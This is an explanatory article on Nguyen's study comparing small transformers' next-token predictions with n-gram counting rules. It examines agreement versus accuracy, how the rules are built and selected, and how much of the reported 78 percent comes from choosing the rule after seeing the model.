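# What agreement between n-gram rules and language model predictions shows about competence

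## Next-token prediction, n-grams and the figures in dispute

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Most current chatbots are built on language models, and most of those models use a neural network design called the transformer. An older kind of program, the n-gram model, makes the same kind of prediction by finding earlier places where the same few words occurred and counting what followed them. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared the two methods at about 40,000 positions in children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Some simple counting rule had the same top prediction as a small transformer at 78 to 79 percent of positions in the stories and 65 to 68 percent in Wikipedia. What these figures show about the transformer is open to dispute, and the answer depends on a few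 terms that are easily confused.

### What a language model predicts

Models read text in tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, as Hanada (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Splitting rare words into pieces lets a moderate vocabulary cover any text. A large model's vocabulary typically holds 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026). Nguyen's vocabulary had 32,678. In one of the test stories, "rhinoceros" takes up four tokens (rh, in, oc, eros) and "Roxy" takes up two.

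Given a context, meaning the tokens before the one to be predicted, a language model returns a next-token distribution, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Kong and colleagues give the example that nearly all the probability should go to "was" after "Yesterday, the weather", and that it should be split among "nice", "bad" and similar words after "Yesterday, the weather was".

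The top-1 prediction is the token with the highest probability. Keeping only that token discards the probabilities. Suppose one predictor gives "nice" 51 percent and "bad" 49, while another gives "nice" 90 percent. Their top-1 predictions agree, although the first predictor gives the two words nearly equal probability. A third predictor that gives "nice" 49 percent and "bad" 51 disagrees with the first, although their distributions are almost identical.

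Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over all tokens. A distribution with all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero. If "was" has 95 percent and one other token has 5 percent, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and eight give 3. When entropy is low, one token dominates, and predictors that are built quite differently will tend to pick it.

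Training a transformer adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. Researchers then test the model on held-out text, which was not used in training, to see how well it predicts new material. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, warn that test sentences which leak into the training text get artificially high probabilities. Nguyen trained on two collections. TinyStories has 480 million tokens of simple children's stories that the language model GPT-4 wrote from templates, and the Wikipedia collection has 4.4 billion tokens. The comparison between the transformer and the counting rules used 100 held-out stories (about 22,000 tokens) and ten held-out stretches of Wikipedia of 2,048 tokens each. The counting rules took their counts from the same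 text the transformer was trained on.

A transformer differs from an n-gram model in how much of the context it can use. Its central operation, attention, computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. In principle, it can do this however far back the tokens are. Kong and colleagues imagine a text in which some people go to a nearby bar, meet friends they have not seen for a long time, and order a... The word "bar" is many tokens back by then, but it is the reason to expect "beer" more than "three course menu", and a transformer can use it directly. Nguyen's stories average about 220 tokens, and the transformer could use everything from the first token on.

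### Counting what came next

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the last of them from the n−1 before it, and its probabilities come from a division:

P(token | context) = (times the context occurs followed by that token) ÷ (times the context occurs)

An n-gram model ignores everything before the last n−1 tokens. Hanada gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram model uses only "city in" to predict the next token, so it may well continue with "India".

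To illustrate the arithmetic with a toy example, suppose the whole training text is six sentences: "the dog loved to play", "the dog loved to run", "the cat loved to play", "the girl wanted to climb", "the girl had to climb" and "the boy began to climb". The task is to predict the next word after "the girl loved to", a phrase that does not appear in the training text.

| Context | Times it occurs | then "climb" | then "play" | then "run" |
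|---|---|---|---|---|
| the girl loved to | 0 | – | – | – |
| girl loved to | 0 | – | – | – |
| loved to | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| to | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The full context never occurs, so its counts can't give a probability. The usual remedy is back-off, which drops the earliest token repeatedly until the remaining context has a count. Here that happens at "loved to", and the prediction is "play" with probability 2/3. (The textbook version shortens the context whenever the particular continuation has a count of zero, while the version Nguyen used stops at the longest run of recent tokens that occurs at all.) Back-off has dropped the word "girl", even though both sentences about the girl end in "climb". A pattern that kept "girl" and "to" but allowed any word between them would have predicted "climb" with probability 1, and Nguyen's rules include such patterns.

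A bigger training text removes the zeros only for short contexts, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with length. Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 words in the works of Shakespeare, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows 844 million different pairs, nearly a thousand for every word Shakespeare wrote, and about 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four. In Kong and colleagues' formula, a given sequence of r tokens appears T/Wʳ times on average in a text of T tokens with a vocabulary of W. For TinyStories, that is 0.45 times for a pair and about 0.000014 times for a triple.

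Such averages exaggerate the problem, since real text is not a random draw and common phrases recur. But counts still fall steeply in real text as sequences get longer. One of Nguyen's held-out stories contains the words "Roxy loved to climb". In the TinyStories training text, "loved to" occurs 546,806 times. The sequence "oxy loved", which includes the second half of the name, occurs four times, so "oxy loved to" can occur at most four times. Hanada searched Google in December 2023 for "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary" and found no exact match, though the sentence is true of tens of thousands of people.

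Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) provide the best measurement in *Infini-gram*. They built an engine that can look up contexts of any length and indexed 360 billion tokens, 750 times the size of TinyStories. For each position in held-out human writing, they found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also appeared in the index. The median length was six tokens. Even with no limit on n, a counting model therefore usually predicts from only a phrase.

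A second weakness of n-gram models, which more text does not fix, is that they generalize only across identical words. Counts for "the dog loved to" do not help predict what follows "the puppy loved to". Jurafsky and Martin explain that neural models represent words that occur in similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, so training on sentences about dogs can also improve predictions about puppies.

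### The figures

Nguyen found that a transformer of 160 million parameters on TinyStories made the same top-1 prediction as the best-fitting rule at 78.0 percent of positions under one measure of fit and 78.9 percent under another. For a transformer of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia, the figures were 65.0 and 67.7 percent. No rule used more than seven tokens of context. Nguyen chose the rule separately at each position, taking whichever came closest to the model's own distribution there, and this by itself raises agreement.

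These are small models by the standards of 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), 2,000 times as many as the larger of Nguyen's two. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference in computation, because Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for any given token. Mistral's Large 4 has one trillion parameters, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Kimi K3 also accepts a million tokens of context, whereas Nguyen trained on sequences of 2,048.

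Model size made little difference to agreement within the small range Nguyen tested. For models of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on one pass through TinyStories, agreement was 77.9, 77.9 and 78.2 percent. This is some reason to doubt that agreement collapses as soon as models grow, but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger that were trained on different text and differ in many other ways.

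### Agreement, accuracy and competence

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which two predictors have the same top token. Accuracy is the share at which a predictor's top token is the next token in the text. The 78 percent figure is top-1 agreement. The same transformer's accuracy on held-out stories was 69.6 percent, and the Wikipedia model's accuracy was 54.9 percent. In both cases, the model's top token matched a rule's more often than it matched the text.

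Agreement can exceed accuracy because two predictors can be wrong together. After "Roxy loved to", both the transformer and the best-fitting rule ranked "play" first, but the next word in the story is "climb". That position counts towards agreement and against the accuracy of both. A little later, after "She", the rule correctly predicted "climbed" while the transformer's top prediction was "would", so the position counts against agreement even though the rule was right. Agreement therefore only loosely constrains the rules' accuracy. If the rules differ from the model at 22 percent of positions, and the model is right at 69.6 percent, the rules could be right at anywhere from 47.6 to 91.6 percent, depending on how often each is right where they differ.

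Agreement and accuracy are easy to confuse because papers use the terms inconsistently. Nguyen calls agreement with the model "top1-accuracy", and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) restates the result as rules matching the model's top prediction with an "accuracy" of up to 68 to 79 percent. Liu and colleagues report that their unlimited n-gram model has 47 percent "agreement" with human-written text, which is accuracy in the terms used here. The 47 percent and Nguyen's 78 percent therefore measure different quantities, and comparing them does not show that Nguyen's rules are far better predictors of text.

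Competence is what a model can reliably do across situations, such as answering questions, translating, or keeping a plot consistent. Jurafsky and Martin separate intrinsic evaluation, which scores a model's predictions on their own, from extrinsic evaluation, which scores the model's results on a task. They argue that only extrinsic evaluation can establish that an improvement helps with the task, though results on the two usually improve together. Accuracy is an intrinsic measure, so it has some connection with competence. Predicting text well takes knowledge. Hanada's example is the phrase "Messi is greater than", where a good guess depends on knowing about football and what the conversation has been about.

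Agreement is even less direct evidence of competence, because it doesn't measure how good either set of predictions is. Two predictors that both answered "the" at every position would agree 100 percent of the time. The comparison also gave the transformer and the rules the real story up to each position, however badly they had guessed the previous token, so neither had to write its own text. A model doing a task has to continue from its own output, where small differences can add up.

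### Two readings

The figures can be read as showing that the transformer is mostly n-gram statistics. For nearly four in five tokens of a children's story, the counts for a few recent tokens lead to the model's own first choice, which seems to leave little for anything deeper to explain. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* cites eleven studies, including Nguyen's, for the finding that the probabilities of neural language models correlate highly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. The opposite reading is that the figure shows little about how the model works or what it can do. Nguyen leans this way. He says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, because nothing in the method establishes beforehand which rule will fit, and he calls it "intuitively clear" that state-of-the-art models go well beyond such rules. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like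 Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, also contrast simple n-gram statistics with the more complex statistics that the best transformers learn. They found that the models closest to n-gram probabilities were also the best at predicting how long people's eyes dwell on words, which suggests that likeness to n-grams is a matter of degree and differs from model to model. The two sides can accept the same numbers and still disagree about how much of the agreement would remain if someone had to name the rule before seeing the model's answer, and about what "mere statistics" would rule out even if all of it remained.

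## How the rules are built, matched to a model and scored

For each position in a test text, Nguyen turned the last few tokens into several hundred search patterns and looked up what had followed each pattern in the training text. Next, he picked the pattern whose continuations came closest to the transformer's next-token distribution, and only afterwards compared the top token from each distribution. The procedure uses only the transformer's output probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on how the transformer computes them.

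### From a context to a pattern

Nguyen keeps each recent token (written +), drops it (−), or replaces it with a wildcard (*) that matches any single token. Suppose the context ends in "the tired dog". Keeping all three tokens gives the pattern "the tired dog", after which "slept" is fairly likely. Dropping the middle token gives "the dog", and "slept" becomes less likely because the pattern no longer includes "tired". Replacing the middle token with a wildcard gives "the * dog", which matches both "the tired dog" and "the brown dog".

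Dropping a token and replacing it with a wildcard have different effects. A dropped token leaves no gap, so "the dog" matches only where "dog" comes directly after "the". A wildcard matches exactly one token.

The three operations loosely imitate the transformer's attention mechanism. Keeping a token corresponds to attending to it, and dropping it corresponds to ignoring it. The wildcard covers cases where a word has to be there but which word it is makes little difference. This analogy inspired the rules, but it isn't evidence that the transformer does anything like these operations.

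A rule turns a pattern into a next-token distribution by counting:

R(t | C) = #{pattern followed by t} ÷ #{pattern followed by anything}

Here C is the context, t is a candidate next token, and # is the number of occurrences in the training text. An n-gram model does the same division, but with an exact phrase instead of a pattern. If every symbol in the template is +, the rule is an ordinary n-gram model.

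The last symbol of a rule's template applies to the most recent token, and the rule drops any earlier tokens the template doesn't cover. For example, with the template + − * + and the context "Then the small brown dog", the final + applies to "dog" and the rule drops "Then".

| | Then | the | small | brown | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | out of reach | + | − | * | + |
| Left in the pattern | | the | | * | dog |

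Suppose the pattern "the * dog" occurs 200 times in the training text, followed by "barked" 90 times, "ran" 60 times, "was" 30 times and "sat" 20 times (these counts are invented). The rule then gives "barked" a probability of 90/200 = 0.45, "ran" 0.30, "was" 0.15 and "sat" 0.10. The * stands for exactly one token, so the 200 occurrences include "the big dog" but not "the small brown dog", and the rule predicts from phrases slightly shorter than the one it is applied to.

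This can be useful, as the story about Roxy the rhinoceros shows. Where the text reads "Roxy loved to", the best-fitting rule in Nguyen's published trace has the pattern ". * loved to". "Roxy" takes up two tokens, so the template must drop one and replace the other with a wildcard. The pattern then matches any sentence that starts with a single token followed by "loved to", such as "She loved to". It has 279,605 matches in TinyStories, about half of all occurrences of "loved to". A pattern that spelled out the name would have had at most four matches.

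The rules also handle rare and unseen text crudely. A token that never followed the pattern in training gets a probability of exactly zero. Long-established methods can move some probability to unseen continuations, but Nguyen left them out for simplicity. If a pattern has no matches, the division is 0/0 and the rule makes no prediction. If it has a single match, the rule gives all the probability to the token that came next. The published trace of the Roxy story lists 56 best-fitting rules, and nine of them are based on one or two matches. For example, the rule chosen after "Roxy loved" is "oxy * loved", which occurs once in 480 million tokens.

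All the counts come from the training text, so a rule can use words from the current story to decide what to look up, but it can't count how often something has happened in the story so far. Nguyen says a study of training statistics leaves out in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is currently reading.

### Three rulesets, and how many rules they hold

Nguyen groups the templates into three rulesets, each of which contains the one before:

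- The suffix ruleset allows only +. Its rules use the last token, the last two, the last three and so on, as ordinary n-gram models do.
- The subgram ruleset allows + and −, so a rule can use any selection of the recent tokens and close up the gaps.
- The full ruleset, which he calls "all", allows +, − and *.

A template covers at most the last M tokens of the context, and the headline figures use M = 7. A seven-symbol template may keep only one or two of the tokens it covers, and it may discard the most recent ones. For example, the template + + − − predicts the next token as if the last two tokens weren't there. Each ruleset also includes a rule that uses no context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text.

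With a limit of seven, the suffix ruleset has eight rules. The subgram ruleset has 128, one for each subset of the seven tokens. The full ruleset is harder to count because different templates can give the same pattern. On "the small brown dog", + − * + and + * − + both give "the * dog". A wildcard at the far left also adds almost nothing, since it only requires that some token come before the phrase. Nguyen accounts for both kinds of duplicate and states in a footnote that the full ruleset has 2, 5, 13, 34, 89, 233 and 378 distinct rules for limits of one to seven.

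The last of these numbers should be 610 by his own counting scheme. Every template that reaches back exactly n tokens starts with +, which leaves n − 1 symbols to choose. Writing neighbouring wildcards before drops avoids counting duplicates, and it forbids the pair "− *". The task is then to count strings of n − 1 symbols, drawn from three, in which that pair never appears. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences has an entry for this problem, *F(2n) = bisection of Fibonacci sequence*, and the answers for n = 1 to 7 are 1, 3, 8, 21, 55, 144 and 377. Each number is three times the previous one minus the one before that, so the seventh is 3 × 144 − 55 = 377.

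| Limit | New rules at this reach | Running total, with the no-context rule | Nguyen's footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 21 | 34 | 34 |
| 5 | 55 | 89 | 89 |
| 6 | 144 | 233 | 233 |
| 7 | 377 | 610 | 378 |

The running totals, which OEIS also lists, continue from 233 to 610. The footnote's 378 is 377 + 1, so Nguyen most likely added the no-context rule to the templates that reach back exactly seven tokens and forgot the 232 shorter ones. The error seems to be in the footnote and not in the experiment, because his formula for the ruleset includes every template up to the limit, and the Roxy trace contains short rules, such as "rh in", that could not have been chosen if the search had covered only full-length templates. The agreement figures therefore stand, but the number of candidates at each position should be 610.

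### Choosing a rule at each position

To compare a rule with the transformer, Nguyen uses the variational distance between their distributions p and q:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The distance is the amount of probability that has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

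He computes this distance for every rule in the ruleset and picks the rule with the smallest distance, which he calls the optimal rule. "Best-fitting rule" is a safer name, because "optimal" can suggest that the rule is the best predictor of the text, and he doesn't choose it by how well it predicts the text. The next table continues the invented example with four of the candidate rules.

| Next token | Transformer | "the * dog" | "brown dog" | "dog" | "the small brown dog" |
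|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barked | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ran | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| was | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| sat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Distance from transformer | | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The pattern "the * dog" is closest to the transformer's prediction, with a distance of 0.05. Both have "barked" as their top token, so the position counts as an agreement. The longest pattern has the same top token but the largest distance. It has very few matches, all followed by "barked", so it gives "barked" a probability of 1, while the transformer gives it a much lower one.

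If the transformer instead gives "ran" 0.38 and "barked" 0.37, with everything else unchanged, the closest rule is still "the * dog", at a distance of 0.08, compared with 0.12 for "brown dog". The transformer's top token is now "ran" and the rule's is still "barked", so the position counts as a disagreement, even though "brown dog" has "ran" on top. Nguyen selects the rule by the similarity of the whole distribution, so its top token can differ from the transformer's. The share of positions where at least one of the 610 rules has the transformer's top token is therefore at least the reported 78 percent, and probably higher.

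He used variational distance because the usual measure in machine learning, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the other. Counting rules give zero probability to most of the vocabulary, so the divergence would be finite in only one direction. Variational distance is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1, which stops a few extreme positions from dominating an average. Another bounded measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, gave similar results.

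### Ties

Counting rules often have no single top token. If a pattern occurs twice and different tokens followed it, each gets a probability of one half. Nguyen handles this by dividing the number of top tokens the two predictors share by the number of different top tokens they have between them:

score = |top(p) ∩ top(q)| ÷ |top(p) ∪ top(q)|

When the rule and the transformer each have one top token, the score is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. If the rule has two tokens tied for the top and the transformer's choice is one of them, the score is 1/2, and with three tied tokens it is 1/3. In practice the ties come from the rules, because a transformer computes its probabilities to many decimal places and its top two are very unlikely to be equal. The headline percentages are averages of these scores, so "78 percent of positions" is a slight simplification.

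This is a reasonable way to score ties. A rule gets partial credit if the right token is among those tied for the highest probability, and the credit falls as more tokens tie, so a rule can't score well by spreading its probability evenly over many tokens.

### A second way of measuring distance

Nguyen repeated the matching with a different measure, the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any single token. In the table above, the L∞ distance between the transformer and "brown dog" is 0.15, the difference for "ran". With this measure, the full ruleset scored 78.9 percent on TinyStories instead of 78.0.

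He reports the improvement without deriving it, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose the transformer gives "play" 0.40, "run" 0.30 and thirty other tokens 0.01 each, and that two rules are available:

- Rule A gives "play" 0.42 and "run" 0.28, and spreads the remaining 0.30 over thirty tokens that the transformer doesn't favour at all.
- Rule B gives "play" 0.34 and "run" 0.36, and matches the transformer exactly on the other thirty.

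Rule B is much closer by variational distance (0.06 against 0.32), because every error rule A makes on unlikely tokens adds to its total. Rule A is closer by L∞ distance (0.02 against 0.06), because none of those small errors exceeds 0.01. Only rule A has the same top token as the transformer. The long tail of unlikely tokens has little effect on L∞ distance and doesn't affect which token is most likely. Rules with few matches are bad at reproducing a tail, since a pattern with 50 matches can't give any token a probability between zero and 2 percent.

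Choosing a rule by L∞ distance guarantees agreement at every position where choosing by variational distance does, and possibly at more. Let g be the gap between the probabilities of the transformer's first and second tokens. If a rule's probabilities are all within less than g/2 of the transformer's, the top token can't change, because its probability falls by less than g/2 and no other token's rises by as much as g/2. The L∞ distance between two distributions is never larger than the variational distance, so wherever the smallest variational distance is below g/2, the smallest L∞ distance is too. At other positions, either measure can give higher agreement. With the suffix rules alone, agreement on TinyStories was slightly lower using L∞ distance (65.2 percent) than using variational distance (65.6 percent).

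L∞ distance can be small even between very different distributions if both are very spread out. If one gives 1 percent to each of a hundred tokens and the other gives 1 percent to each of a hundred other tokens, their L∞ distance is only 0.01, but their variational distance is 1. An untrained transformer gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so by L∞ distance it would appear to fit many useless rules. Nguyen used variational distance in the main body of the paper because he also wanted to follow models through training.

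### Models and test texts

Nguyen trained the TinyStories model on four passes through the stories, so that every n-gram had a fair chance of influencing it while training updates were still large. The Wikipedia model made one pass through its much larger training text. He compared each model with the rules at every position in its held-out texts, about 22,000 positions for the stories and 20,480 for Wikipedia.

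He gave the rules and the transformer the same evidence. For training, he joined the documents end to end and cut them into sequences of 2,048 tokens, which split some documents in two. He counted n-grams only after making the cuts, so no n-gram includes tokens from two different sequences, which the transformer never processed together. A rule that uses the previous seven tokens needs counts for n-grams of up to eight tokens, including the one it predicts, so he built a database of every n-gram up to that length that occurred in the training sequences.

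Nguyen released the datasets and the n-gram statistics, but not the code for the experiments. The agreement figures come from single trained models and have no error bars. Positions within a document are not independent, because the same words recur, as Latin species names do in some Wikipedia articles. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the standard error for 22,000 independent positions, which would be about 0.3 percentage points on the 78 percent figure and similar for Wikipedia. With only ten Wikipedia sequences, one that scored 20 points below the others would lower the average by two points. The first decimal place is useful for comparing two methods on the same test positions, as with the two distance measures, but means little as an estimate for Wikipedia in general.

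### The headline figures

| Test text | Model | Rule chosen by variational distance | Rule chosen by L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 160 million parameters | 78.0% | 78.9% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 billion parameters | 65.0% | 67.7% |

All four figures use the full ruleset with a limit of seven tokens. Changing the distance measure moves the result by 2.7 points on Wikipedia but only 0.9 on TinyStories. This may be because an encyclopedia allows more continuations at a typical position, so its distributions have longer tails, which the two measures treat differently.

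Agreement is 11 to 13 points lower on Wikipedia. Nguyen describes this result as a balance of two effects. Wikipedia is more complex, which makes prediction harder, but its training text is about nine times as large, so the rules have more n-grams to draw on. The comparison does not separate these effects.

The paper's abstract has two versions with different numbers. In a preprint version, Nguyen gives 78 percent for TinyStories and no figure for Wikipedia. In the version for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, he gives 79 percent for TinyStories and 68 percent for Wikipedia. The TinyStories figure changed because he chose the rules differently, not because the model improved. Choosing them by variational distance gives 78 percent, and choosing them by L∞ distance gives 78.9. The main text of the published paper still presents 78 percent as the principal result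 and mentions 79 as an alternative.

The Wikipedia figure also changed between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, Nguyen obtained 64.5 percent using L∞ distance and rules that used up to six tokens of context. Extending the rules to seven tokens raised the figure to the published 67.7 percent. The 64.5 is easy to confuse with the later 65.0 percent, which is the seven-token rules' score by variational distance.

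*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* attributes the spread in its range of 68 to 79 percent to the dataset and the procedure for finding the rule, but both ends of that range come from the L∞ procedure and only the dataset differs. Including both procedures would widen the range to 65 to 79 percent. The measure Nguyen uses in his main text gives 78 percent for the stories and 65 percent for Wikipedia, while L∞ gives 79 and 68 percent. Quoting 78 percent for the stories and 68 percent for Wikipedia therefore mixes the two measures.

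### Description without explanation

Nguyen says the rules describe predictions without explaining them, a statement based on his distinction between form and selection. Form is whether a prediction resembles some simple function of the training counts, and selection is which function it resembles at a given position and why. His method addresses only form, and he leaves explaining selection to future work.

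The Roxy trace shows how little the name of the chosen rule may reveal. After "there lived a rhinoceros", the best-fitting rule in the full ruleset is "lived", four wildcards and "eros", while the best-fitting rule in the subgram ruleset is the whole phrase "lived a rhinoceros". Each has 41 matches. Every match for the phrase also matches the wildcard pattern, so the equal counts mean that both rules match the same 41 places. They therefore make identical predictions and are equally far from the transformer. This means the fit can't be used to tell whether the words in the middle are irrelevant, as the wildcard rule suggests, or all matter, as the full phrase suggests.

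In the preprint, Nguyen also describes the transformer and the rules as a single combined predictor. The transformer produces a distribution, and the system outputs the nearest distribution available from the rules. The 78 percent then measures how often the transformer's first choice stays the same when its distribution is replaced with one from this small set. The combined system is a working predictor, but it has to run the transformer at every token to find out which rule to use.

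## How much agreement comes from choosing the rule afterwards

Nguyen chose each rule after looking at the transformer's prediction, so his 78 percent includes matches that nobody could have identified beforehand. His results for back-off, which can be applied without seeing the prediction, give a first estimate of how many. With up to seven tokens of context, back-off had the same top token as the transformer at 56.7 percent of positions in the stories and 43.9 percent in Wikipedia. Agreement was 21 points higher on each text when he could choose the rule after seeing the model's distribution.

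### From one fixed rule to 610 candidates

| Rules available at each position | Number | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off, fixed in advance | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Suffix ruleset | 8 | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Subgram ruleset | 128 | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Full ruleset | 610 | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Going from back-off to the suffix ruleset adds 8.9 points on both texts. This gain comes only from choosing the rule afterwards, because both methods use the same eight distributions, one for each length of recent context from zero to seven tokens. Back-off uses the longest context that has a match, while the best-fitting suffix rule uses the length whose distribution is closest to the transformer's.

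The 8.9 points are the gain over back-off from choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. The gain over the best fixed policy could be smaller. Back-off is crude, since it chooses a seven-token phrase that occurs once over a five-token phrase that occurs a thousand times. A fixed policy that ignored very rare phrases might well agree with the transformer more often.

The next two steps are harder to interpret. Allowing dropped tokens raises agreement by 5.5 points on both TinyStories and Wikipedia, and adding wildcards raises it by another 6.9 points on TinyStories and 6.7 on Wikipedia. The richer patterns may capture something about language that plain phrases miss, but each step also gives the selector many more candidates, which produce extra matches whether or not they capture anything. Separating the two effects would require scoring gapped or wildcard rules fixed in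 advance, and the only fixed rule Nguyen reports is back-off.

The steps are nearly the same size on both texts. Almost the whole difference between the stories and Wikipedia is already there in the back-off scores, and the freedom to choose adds about 21 points to either. (As a share of the positions that back-off misses, the gain is larger for the stories, at 49 percent against 38.)

The effect of longer contexts on Wikipedia shows the difference between a fixed rule and a chosen one more starkly.

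| Tokens of context allowed | Rules in the full ruleset | Back-off | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 36.8% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 13 | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 34 | 43.9% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 89 | 43.7% | 58.5% |
| 6 | 233 | 43.8% | 61.9% |
| 7 | 610 | 43.9% | 65.0% |

Back-off did no better with seven tokens than with four, probably because most long phrases from an encyclopedia article don't appear in the training text, and those that do appear only a few times. Over the same range, agreement with the best-fitting rule rose by 10.6 points, while the number of candidate rules rose from 34 to 610. Plain suffix rules account for only a little of that 10.6-point rise, since agreement with the best of them rose from 50.3 to 52.8 percent.

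Agreement was also still rising when Nguyen stopped adding context. The seventh token added 4.0 points on TinyStories and 3.1 on Wikipedia, and an eighth would probably have added more. The headline figures therefore partly reflect where he stopped, rather than a limit on how well n-gram statistics can describe the model.

### Why more candidates give more matches

Suppose the context is "the cat sat by the" and three rules are available, with these invented distributions:

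| Next token | "by the" | "sat by the" | "cat * * the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| fire | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| door | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose three transformers disagree about the next word. The first gives "river" 0.5, "fire" 0.3 and "door" 0.2. The second gives "fire" 0.5, "door" 0.3 and "river" 0.2, and the third gives "door" 0.5, "river" 0.3 and "fire" 0.2. Each is at a variational distance of 0.1 from the rule that shares its top token and at least 0.3 from the other two rules. All three transformers therefore agree with their best-fitting rule, although no two agree with each other. Any one rule chosen beforehand would match exactly one of the three.

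Engineers use the same effect to make language models faster. In speculative decoding, a method that takes little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks several guesses at once, which can take about as long as producing one token. In *The N-Grammys*, Stewart, Trager and colleagues (2024) took their guesses from a table of what a model predicts when it sees only the last token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the table's first choice seldom matched the model's actual next token, but the right token was often among the table's top few. When they submitted the top 25 candidates, each extended to two tokens, the model produced about 50 percent more tokens per run. The gain came from giving the same table more chances to match. The extra guesses do no harm in this setting because the large model has to run anyway and the number of guesses is known.

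Nguyen describes the extreme case, in which the ruleset has one rule for each of the 32,678 tokens in the vocabulary, and each rule gives its own token a probability of 1 whatever the context. One rule always predicts "play", another always predicts "climb", and so on. The rule closest to a model's prediction is then always the one for the model's top token, so agreement is 100 percent even though none of the rules contains any information about language.

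*Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models* (Neubig and Dyer, 2016) shows how to rewrite an ordinary neural language model as a weighted mixture of these one-token rules without changing its probabilities. A neural network computes the weights from the context. In a formal sense, every neural language model therefore chooses among trivial rules, and all of its knowledge is in how it chooses. Choosing among n-gram rules lies somewhere between this extreme and using a single fixed rule, which leaves no choice to make, but the agreement figure doesn't show where.

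### Whether the falling distance answers the objection

Nguyen replies that one-token rules would usually be far from the model's distribution even when they match its top token. If a model divides its probability evenly between two tokens, a rule that predicts only one of them is 0.5 away from the model's distribution. His rulesets get closer to the model as he enlarges them. He takes this as evidence that larger rulesets approximate the model better and don't just offer more tokens to match.

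| Ruleset | Average distance, TinyStories | Average distance, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Back-off | 0.466 | 0.600 |
| Suffix | 0.381 | 0.483 |
| Subgram | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| Full | 0.274 | 0.388 |

The direction of this trend is not evidence, because adding rules can't increase the smallest distance in the set. Each ruleset contains the one before it, and the suffix ruleset contains whatever distribution back-off uses, so the old closest rule is still available. If Nguyen had added 500 rules made from random numbers, the average distance would have stayed the same or fallen. A single fixed rule's average distance can rise with more context, and back-off's did on Wikipedia, from 0.597 with four tokens of context to 0.600 with seven.

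The size of the drop could still be informative. The average distance drops from back-off to the full ruleset by 0.192 on TinyStories and 0.212 on Wikipedia. Whether these drops are large depends on how much a useless ruleset of the same size would reduce the distance, and nobody has measured that.

For the one-token rules, however, we can estimate the distance from figures that Nguyen reports. A rule that gives token t a probability of 1 is at a distance of 1 − p(t) from the model, where p(t) is the model's probability for t. The average distance to the closest of these rules is therefore one minus the average probability of the model's top token. If the model's confidence is about right, so that tokens it gives a 70 percent probability are correct about 70 percent of the time, that average probability is about equal to the model's accuracy. The accuracy was 69.6 percent on TinyStories and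 54.9 percent on Wikipedia, so the average distances to the closest one-token rule would be about 0.30 and 0.45, respectively.

These estimates count against the reply. A ruleset with no knowledge of language would come closer to the transformer's predictions than back-off or the suffix rules do on both texts, and closer than the subgram rules do on TinyStories, because many positions are easy to match. Where the model gives one token 95 percent, a rule that gives that token 100 percent is at a distance of only 0.05, and such positions lower the average distance.

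Part of this conclusion holds without assuming anything about the model's confidence. On Wikipedia, the transformer gave the actual next token an average probability of 0.438. The average probability of its top token must be at least that high, so the trivial rules have an average distance of at most 0.562, which is below back-off's 0.600.

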